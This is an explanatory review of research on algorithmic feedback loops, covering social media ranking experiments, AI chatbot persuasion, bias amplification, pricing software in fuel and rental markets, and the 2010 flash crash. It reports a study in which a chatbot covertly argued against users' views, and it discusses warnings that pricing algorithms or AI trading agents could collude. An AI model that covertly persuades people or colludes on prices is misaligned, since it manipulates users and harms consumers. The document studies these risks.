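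Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in spring 2023. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.135, or about 0.19. A provocative political post with a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.015 + 0.54, or about 0.56, so it appears higher in the feed. The formula took points off for likely complaints, but an angry reply counted as much as a friendly one. The user's reaction then becomes data for the next prediction, which creates a feedback loop.

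*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users want the tweets that an engagement-ranking formula selects. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet.

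The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 SD. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. An increase of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 54% of it. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading these tweets, by 0.17 SD.

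Users said they wanted slightly more of what the algorithm chose overall (0.06 SD), but less of the political tweets it chose (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement is therefore a tolerable proxy for what people want from most of their feed, but a poor one for what they want from political tweets. *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (Stanford University, 2026) describes a similar gap among 715 users of X, whose feeds tended to promote posts that conflicted with their stated values.

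When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Ranking the less hostile tweet higher when users wanted two equally avoided most of this loss. However, they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, while a platform has millions.

These comparisons show what an algorithm selects and how people feel just after reading it. To learn whether weeks of reading those selections change people, researchers have to give different people different feeds.

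### Switching the algorithm off

The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both, worked with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers moved a random sample of consenting users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But over three months, neither their political opinions nor their hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation) changed detectably.

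Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They left the feed algorithm on but cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36%. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users partly offset the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

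These are good experiments, and they count against the popular view that an algorithm traps people in echo chambers and a better one would free them. They are weaker evidence on whether Facebook had already changed its users. Nyhan and colleagues could not measure the effects of earlier use or of exposure over many years. Politics also made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so even a large change in the feed made only a small change to the political content that person saw. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues noted that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the standard feed in Guess and colleagues' comparison contained less misinformation than usual.

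### Switching the algorithm on

Until 2026, hardly anyone had tested the effect of switching a feed algorithm on rather than off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both. The researchers worked without the company's help, using a setting that let users of X choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023 they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The experiment tested switching the algorithm on for the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and switching it off for everyone else.

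Switching it on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an overall index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move opinions back. The raw percentages at the end of the study show the pattern:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put Republican issues first | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
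| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

If turning the algorithm off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the opinion index would have moved by about −0.12 SD. The estimated change was +0.02 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so a full reversal is very unlikely. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation. The results from X and Meta's platforms therefore don't support the claim that the ranking algorithm makes users more hostile to opponents than a chronological feed does.

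The proposed explanation is that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed, more posts from political activists (27% of the feed, against 22%) and fewer from news organisations (11%, against 27%). Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists' posts would keep arriving after the user switched the algorithm off. Among the few hundred participants who let the researchers record their feeds, switching the algorithm on left their chronological feeds with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than they would otherwise have had.

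This would also explain why people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, but people who kept using it without its ranking algorithm in a 2020 experiment did not. Those who left also stopped seeing the accounts they followed.

The main weakness is that Gauthier and colleagues randomised who switched feeds, but not which feed people started with. The evidence for the effect of switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people who had chosen a chronological feed, and they may react differently to an algorithm from people who accept the default. The researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as a wish for control. A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people.

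### Why the asymmetry matters for accumulation

If an algorithm's influence ended as soon as people stopped using it, the harm at any time would depend only on how many people were using it then, and a regulator or a worried user could end the harm quickly. If some of the influence persists, the effects of separate exposures can add up, and switching the algorithm off would not undo them.

X's users had control in the sense that they could stop the process by changing a setting with one click. But doing so did not restore the opinions they would otherwise have had. They could also have unfollowed the new accounts, though they would first have needed to know that these accounts mattered.

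To accumulate, however, the effect must keep growing as well as persist, and the table hints that it may not keep growing. After seven weeks, the people who had just switched to the algorithm looked much like those who had used it all along. This comparison is not random, because the two groups differed from the start. Still, it fits a one-off shift better than continued growth. A pessimist could reply that a one-off shift across a whole population is already a large effect, and that the next change to the algorithm could cause another.

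The experiment also doesn't show that nobody was in control, since X's owner could change the ranking at any time. A feed that moves opinion in a direction its users didn't choose may be a problem of concentrated power more than of drift. A shift towards conservative positions is not in itself a harm, but a private ranking rule can cause such a shift without users noticing, and that would worry people of any party.

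### Moving only the hostile posts

Comparing whole feeds tests many changes at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed only users' exposure to posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. Their browser extension used an LLM to find these posts and re-sorted X's algorithmic feed as it loaded. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users used X as normal for three days, then spent a week with the extension moving such posts down, adding more of them, or leaving the feed unchanged.

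People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, gives the effect as about two points. In the United States, such ratings have taken roughly three years to fall by that much. The true effect of seeing fewer posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The researchers took the final measurement within a day or so of the end of the experiment, so the study does not show how long the change lasted. Anger changed while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards.

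The extension moved down about 85 posts a day for the average user in one group and added only about 11 in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. Nyhan and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar asymmetry for posts from like-minded sources, where adding them may increase polarisation by more than removing them reduces it.

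So ranking can change hostility, even though X's actual algorithm did not measurably change it compared with a chronological feed. The two findings are compatible, because a chronological feed on X also contains plenty of hostile posts. About half the posts Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political.

The argument about competition depends partly on whether platforms would lose money by showing fewer hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent or in likes and reposts, but their sample was too small to detect modest losses. In an experiment described in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), reducing toxic content cut daily time on Facebook by about 9%, and users saw and clicked on fewer adverts. A company may therefore lose revenue if it cleans up its feed and its competitors don't. Northwestern University (2026)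 reports a more hopeful two-month comparison. A feed that gave less prominence to extreme and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before, though that doesn't show that advertising revenue would stay the same.

### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a person's own objections, and experiments suggest this makes it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants stated their views before and after an LLM tried to change those views. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared leading models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Where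 is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the humans did.

In all these studies, people had a conversation meant to persuade them, which few people do voluntarily. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

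Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli reaches a similar view, citing the lack of visible AI persuasion in real politics.

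If none of that 0.034 SD faded, repeating it every eight weeks for a year would add up to about 0.22 SD. If it faded as fast as in the British study, where about 40% remained after a month, less than a fifth would remain after each eight-week period, and the total would level off at around 0.04 SD however long the exposure continued. The same arithmetic applies to a feedback loop with a gain well below 1. Nobody has measured how fast covert persuasion fades, but the British study's rate seems more plausible than no fading.

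The result is strong evidence against the fear that a company or government could quietly change a population's views by adjusting a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the lonely user whom Li and colleagues imagined, whose assistant keeps agreeing that other people can't be trusted. The chatbot in the experiment opposed people's beliefs, and agreement may affect people differently. People may also discuss their own troubles with a chatbot every evening, far more often than they discuss economic policy.

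### Small biases passed back and forth

In 2025, the neuroscientists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether people and AI can amplify a bias without anyone intending it. Participants glimpsed 12 faces and judged whether the group looked happier or sadder on average. They answered "sadder" 53% of the time, although it was correct only half the time. An AI system trained on their answers classified the groups as sadder 65% of the time, because favouring the more common answer is an easy way to improve accuracy on noisy data.

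New participants then gave their own judgement, saw the AI's and could change their minds. When the two disagreed, people switched about a third of the time, compared with about one time in nine when the other judgement came from a person. Their own first judgements also shifted, from an even split to about 56% "sadder". The bias had roughly doubled, from 3 points to about 6, after passing from people to the AI and back to people.

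The experiment covers only one pass through the loop, so it doesn't show that the bias would keep doubling. In a related task, working with an accurate AI made people more accurate. The loop spreads whatever the AI has learned, and a developer who checks the training data can stop a bias early. Participants were poorly placed to stop it because they often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

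Experts also defer to AI in professional work, where they have more time to think than people judging faces for half a second. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to expand or end a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their decisions, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

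No choice in that study was wrong, so following the agent did not reduce accuracy. The danger arises when thousands of analysts use the same model. In the experiment, coin flips made the agents favour different choices, but copies of one real model would mostly favour the same ones. Analysts who believe they have checked one another's work independently would then be part of an algorithmic monoculture, and readers could not detect this from the analysts' written reasons.

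### Whether AI help makes people's work more alike

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from an LLM. Readers preferred the stories written with AI ideas, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were about 10% more similar to one another. Each writer benefited from the help but contributed to a loss of variety for readers as a group, which economists would call an externality.

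Studies of other tasks have found similar results. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-examined experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. When asked to invent a toy that uses a fan and a brick, nine people who had used ChatGPT chose the same name independently, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals. AI suggestions drew the Indian participants towards American ways of writing and saved them less time than they saved the Americans.

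How a model is trained seems to affect whether it makes people's writing more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found in 2024 that people's essays became more similar when they wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used an earlier model without that training. This agrees with Begin and colleagues' finding that preference training leads models to make the same errors.

The on/off asymmetry may occur here as well. Qinghan Liu and colleagues followed 61 students who did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT. When the researchers took ChatGPT away, those students' creativity immediately fell back to its old level, but their ideas were still unusually alike 30 days later. If this held for people in general, it would be a clear case of harm that outlasts its cause, but a study of 61 students at one university is not enough to establish that.

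In a larger online experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, however, more than 800 people from over 40 countries saw earlier participants' ideas mixed with AI ones before adding their own. High exposure to AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied rather than less, but no more creative. Participants saw several suggestions alongside human work and did not ask a chatbot for an answer. AI may narrow the range of what people produce when everyone asks it the same question, but widen it when its ideas are mixed with people's own ideas.

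### What assigning individuals leaves out

Almost all these experiments change the software for some people and leave the rest of society as it was. This makes them reliable but limits what they can measure. Suppose using a feed adds *a* to a person's hostility, and living among other users adds *b* × *s*, where *s* is the share of the population that uses it. Both groups in an experiment live in the same society, so *b* × *s* is the same for both and cancels out when they are compared. The experiment therefore measures only *a*, while taking a society from no users to all users would change hostility by *a* + *b*.

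The second term could be large. If angry posts reach more people, politicians and journalists learn to write them, and people with a chronological feed read them too. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility about their own study, and it applies equally to the null results from Meta. The second term could also be negative, for example if people who see their friends grow more extreme become more careful. None of the feed experiments can show whether it is positive or negative.

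Trials of AI advice have the same problem. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to a short conversation with an AI assistant about inflation and their household budget. The assistant generally told them to spend less, and the advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Spending less may be sensible for one household, but if millions took the same advice in the same month, shops would sell less and some of those households would lose income. A trial of 4,000 people in a country of more than 300 million cannot detect that effect.

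Researchers could assign whole schools or towns instead of individuals, but they would need many of them and, usually, the platform's help. Economists have come closest by using natural experiments. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got access to Facebook earlier or later between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened when it arrived. This comparison captures effects on the whole campus, including students who never joined. But Facebook had no engagement-ranked feed for most of that period, so the harm they found came from something other than ranking.

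The experiments are also short. The longest of the feed and persuasion experiments described here lasted about three months, while the accumulative argument concerns effects over years. Platforms also change faster than journals publish. The Meta results describe feeds from 2020, and the X results describe summer 2023, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. Companies can change a ranking rule during a study without telling anyone. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a research centre at New York University, notes that platforms rarely cooperate with outsiders. Browser extensions like Piccardi and colleagues' are useful because they let researchers repeat a test whenever the feed changes, without the platform's help, at least for people who read the feed on a computer rather than a phone.

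## Evidence from real prices and trading

Records of real prices and trades can show what happens when a whole market adopts a piece of software, and they reflect the behaviour of customers, rivals and managers, which simulated markets leave out. But nobody assigns the software at random. A petrol station that buys a pricing program may differ from its neighbours in other ways, so economists have to estimate what it would have charged without the program.

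### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany makes petrol stations disclose their prices, and the data are public. This helps researchers, but it also lets a pricing program track every rival's prices. Software that learns from past prices, sales and costs became widely available to the stations in 2017, and its developers say most customers let it run without human intervention. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how the software's wide adoption affected competition.

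No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them explain the method in a summary, Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They followed four markers at each station:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of its response to competitors' price changes
- its response to shocks in the price of crude oil
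- its response to local weather

For each marker, a statistical test identified the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software arrived.

Adopters may also have had unusual margins for other reasons. For example, a station that faces a new competitor might buy software because its profits are falling. The economists therefore used an instrument, a factor that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology at all its stations regardless of local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%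 on average. The estimate could still be wrong if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better than managers do, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rival. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted it. Once all the stations in a market had adopted it, each was also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, while its response to price increases didn't change. The same kind of retaliation held prices up in some of the simulated markets.

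Some sources still cite older figures from a 2020 draft of this study, in which Assad and colleagues reported increases of 9% on average and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted algorithmic pricing. The percentages refer to the margin, which is what the station keeps after paying for the fuel. If a station kept 10 cents on a litre priced at €1.40, a 40% higher margin would add 4 cents, or about 3%, to what the driver pays.

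The study cannot show whether rivals bought the same program or different ones. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies, and point out that in most countries a firm breaks no law by adopting pricing software on its own. They want regulators to take a census of which stations use which program.

Sweden offers a useful comparison because the data show which station used which software and when. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found that only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed prices far more often, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Because so few stations used AI, most of those that did probably competed with stations that had none. In Germany too, margins in small markets did not rise when only some stations adopted AI.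 Most Swedish stations used simpler programs that follow fixed rules. In markets with two competitors, these programs also responded to price cuts faster than human managers.

### Rents set with shared software

American landlords often buy their pricing software from the same supplier. RealPage sells YieldStar, a program that recommends rents, and in December 2017 it bought its main competitor, LRO. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), landlords use a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four rentals in multifamily buildings.

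This can give a market with many owners very few sources of pricing advice. Economists measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and the US Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) calculated a total below 80 for apartment ownership in the cities they modelled, but one approaching 3,000 for pricing software in Seattle. This is a clear case of algorithmic monoculture, though a shared program can cause harm here without making errors.

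Calder-Wang and Kim collected rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. They relied on old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies used the software. They had to distinguish between two ways that software can raise rents. It can help a landlord react faster when demand rises, which is ordinary competition, or it can recommend the rents that would maximise the combined profits of all its users.

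A recession helps separate the two, because a landlord who reacts faster should charge less during one. From 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged lower rents than similar landlords who didn't, and they filled more apartments. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. So the software made rents more responsive, and some tenants benefited.

Users of the program also charged higher rents and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more of the other buildings used it, which is a sign of coordination. If the software only made its users react faster, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as it spreads. The number of buildings using the rival program had no significant effect. But higher local costs could produce a similar pattern, so the economists added a more formal test.

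They first estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. From this they calculated the markup a landlord would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of one program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's costs. If an assumption about profit is correct, the unexplained part of the costs it implies should be unrelated to factors that affect only markups. By this test, joint profit among users of the same program fit the data better from 2009 to 2017, with scores of 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for RealPage (anything above 1.96 is statistically significant). They found no significant coordination between users of different programs. For 2018 and 2019, after the merger, the score for full coordination among all RealPage's customers was an inconclusive 1.48.

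The economists did not see the algorithms, so they can't say how joint pricing came about. Someone could have written it into the code, or the programs could have learned it. It could also be a mistake, because a program that ignores competitors' reactions, or underestimates how many renters leave when the rent rises, will recommend rents that are too high.

Estimates of the cost to renters differ widely:

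| Estimate | Extra rent per apartment per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, users of each program coordinate separately (2019) | $25 | about $1.3 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, all RealPage customers coordinate (2019) | $53 | about $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers (2023) | $70 | more than $3.8 billion |

The first two totals come from multiplying the monthly cost by 4.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion for the first, more than their monthly figure implies. The Council's numbers appear in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC.

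The Council's estimate is not independent confirmation, because it uses two numbers from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains the method. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 4.79% of its demand. If all buildings raise their rents by 1% together, they lose only 1.93%, because renters have fewer places to go. The Council assumed that landlords using the software face a loss between these values, depending on how many apartments use it. Under the textbook rule for setting the most profitable price, rents would rise by almost 5% where a quarter of apartments use the software, and by less than 2% where a tenth do. The calculation assumes that landlords using the software coordinate, so it can't show whether they do.

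### What the RealPage settlement left open

Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the Department of Justice sued in August 2024, accusing RealPage of an unlawful scheme to reduce competition among landlords. RealPage settled with the Department in November 2025. According to *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, the settlement bars RealPage from using data less than 12 months old, using real-time information about leases, or modeling areas smaller than a state. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The Department also settled with two of the largest landlords that used the software, and a federal court gave preliminary approval to 26 settlements with renters.

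No court has found that RealPage or its customers broke the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, or that the software raised rents. Calder-Wang and Kim say their results cannot settle the legal question. State cases and suits against other software companies were still ongoing in early 2026. New York has banned algorithmic pricing of rents, and RealPage is challenging the ban on constitutional grounds.

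Doane and colleagues argue that landlords' shared pricing software has had only a small effect on rents. They take the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper to imply an increase of roughly 1.5%, whereas cartels typically overcharge by more than 10%. They attribute the small effect to high occupancy, which averaged 94.3% in American apartments in February 2026. At that level, a 200-apartment building has about 11 empty apartments, so it can take in only a few of the tenants who leave when a competitor raises its rent. Landlords therefore lose few tenants to one another even when they set rents separately, and they gain little more by coordinating.

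They also think the settlement may backfire. Landlords have a reason to cut rents when they know that competitors have empty apartments, but RealPage's program can no longer use up-to-date information about competitors' vacancies. They say pricing software also lowers rents by improving forecasts, which makes landlords less tempted to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a richer tenant. Two of the four authors, Froeb and Tschantz, disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

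The point about full buildings convincingly explains why the increase was small. The claim that shared data lower rents is harder to accept, because it rests on theory and computer experiments. It also predicts higher occupancy, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim found lower occupancy where more buildings shared a program. But their test has a weakness because it treats each rent as a one-off decision, while Doane and colleagues' argument depends on the value of waiting for a better tenant. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effect of pooling information from that of collusion.

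A 1.5% rent increase can still be a large harm, since it comes to $25 a month, or $300 a year, for each of 4.2 million households. It is also hard to notice, because a tenant sees only one rent and can't compare it with the rent that separate pricing would have produced. Landlords had been adopting the software since about 2006, roughly 16 years before the first lawsuits. Once the authorities acted, they could influence pricing through a single agreement, because most of the market used one company's software.

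### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial market prices can swing sharply within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September. Prices were already unusually volatile that day and buyers were scarce.

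The trigger was a sale by a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a fall in price. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

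The company used a program that sold contracts equal to 9% of the number the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a similar sale earlier, it combined human traders with programs that did take price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

| Time in New York | What happened |
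|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. They trade nearly 140,000 contracts in the process. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders remain for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises. |
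| 2:40 to 3:00 | In over 300 individual securities, more than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

High-frequency traders use fast computers to buy and sell within moments and rarely hold much. Those who bought contracts from the fund soon resold them, often to one another. In one period of about 15 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) identifies this feedback between trading volume and the program's selling as the loop behind the crash.

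A rough calculation shows when such a loop becomes unstable. Suppose each contract the program sells produces *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, counting the sale itself and each time the contract is resold. The program then sells 9% of that volume, so the gain is 0.09 × *k*. If contracts change hands five times, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at less than twice its normal level. If they change hands 12 times, the gain is 1.08 and sales accelerate until the program runs out of contracts or something stops the trading. The rule that is safe in a calm market could therefore become dangerous just because other traders resell contracts more quickly.

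In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts over four days to study what the other traders did. They identified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders, whose trading followed price movements in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. But these traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and together with slower intermediaries they held no more than 6,000, so a sale of 75,000 was far more than they could absorb.

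So each program followed its usual rule, and together they produced a crash. The fast traders neither malfunctioned nor changed their strategy. More than half of the fund's contracts were still unsold when the pause began, and the program sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next few minutes, while the price was rising. The size of the sale alone therefore can't explain the fall, which also required buyers to disappear.

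The official account has critics. Kirilenko and colleagues mention research suggesting that the usual link between the price of the E-mini and the price of a fund holding the same shares may have broken down. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. Economists disagree about how much those orders mattered, but the crash is no longer a clear example of harm without bad intent.

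### Why a five-second pause worked

The pause came from a safeguard that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already built into its trading system. If a chain of automatic orders would move the E-mini more than 6 points in either direction, the system stopped all trades for five seconds. Duffy (2010), then chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new opening price, as it does every morning.

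This broke the loop by giving buyers time to return. It worked because all trading in the E-mini takes place on one exchange. Shares trade on many exchanges, where the trouble continued for another quarter of an hour. Some shares sold for absurd prices, often because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price fell. The exchanges later cancelled the worst of these trades.

After the official findings, CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits in other markets. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists the official findings and the recommendations of a joint committee that advised the two regulators. In June 2010, the SEC had already approved a five-minute pause for any large company's share that rose or fell by 10% within five minutes. A stricter system replaced it in 2013.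 The new system blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also tightened the circuit breakers for the whole American stock market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

Under these rules, the 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and markets reopened each time. The rules also caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when exchanges paused individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, and some investors couldn't tell what a fund was worth because the shares it held were not trading. On balance, this history is evidence that people can stop a dangerous loop quickly if someone has built the means beforehand. But a pause does little about slow harm, such as harm from the way rents were set, where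 a five-second halt would have made no noticeable difference.

### Warnings about AI traders

The crash of 2010 involved simple algorithms. The fund's program followed a short, fixed rule, and the feedback loop did not require software that learns or reasons. A crash caused by AI agents is still a forecast, although financial authorities have begun to take the risk more seriously.

In October 2025, authorities saw no systemic risk from AI trading. By April 2026 they were focusing on tests for herding, and in June Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech on AI agents, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She told central bankers that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and might now be growing faster still. She wanted to ensure that the next surprise of this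 kind did not test financial stability. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the main concern is agents reacting in unison, which could amplify price swings and might need new regulation.

The Bank is also looking at ways to switch such agents off, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch removes particular traders while the rest of the market stays open. That helps if one agent is behaving strangely. Switching off many agents could also help if they are all selling together, but if they are the main buyers, it would leave the market with few buyers, as at 2:45 p.m. on the day of the flash crash.

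In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said autonomous agents could collude, as well as make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's own assessment that month, which covered many agents responding to similar information, or to one another, across payments, trading and investment services.

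Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has raised the subject with the G20 group of large economies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes Bailey's warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20. In 2024 the Board warned that trades could become more correlated if many firms use similar models and data, and that finance might come to rely on a few AI suppliers. A year later it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data.

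These warnings concern what could happen, and much of the reasoning behind them comes from theory and simulated markets. The officials have looked closely at the subject, but their job is to worry about rare disasters, so their warnings are weak evidence that a disaster is likely. Some practitioners think that agents trading on their own account are still far off. Banks have good reason to be careful, since they pay for their software's mistakes and have to explain their trades to regulators. An LLM that needs a second to answer is also too slow for a trader who competes in thousandths of a second.

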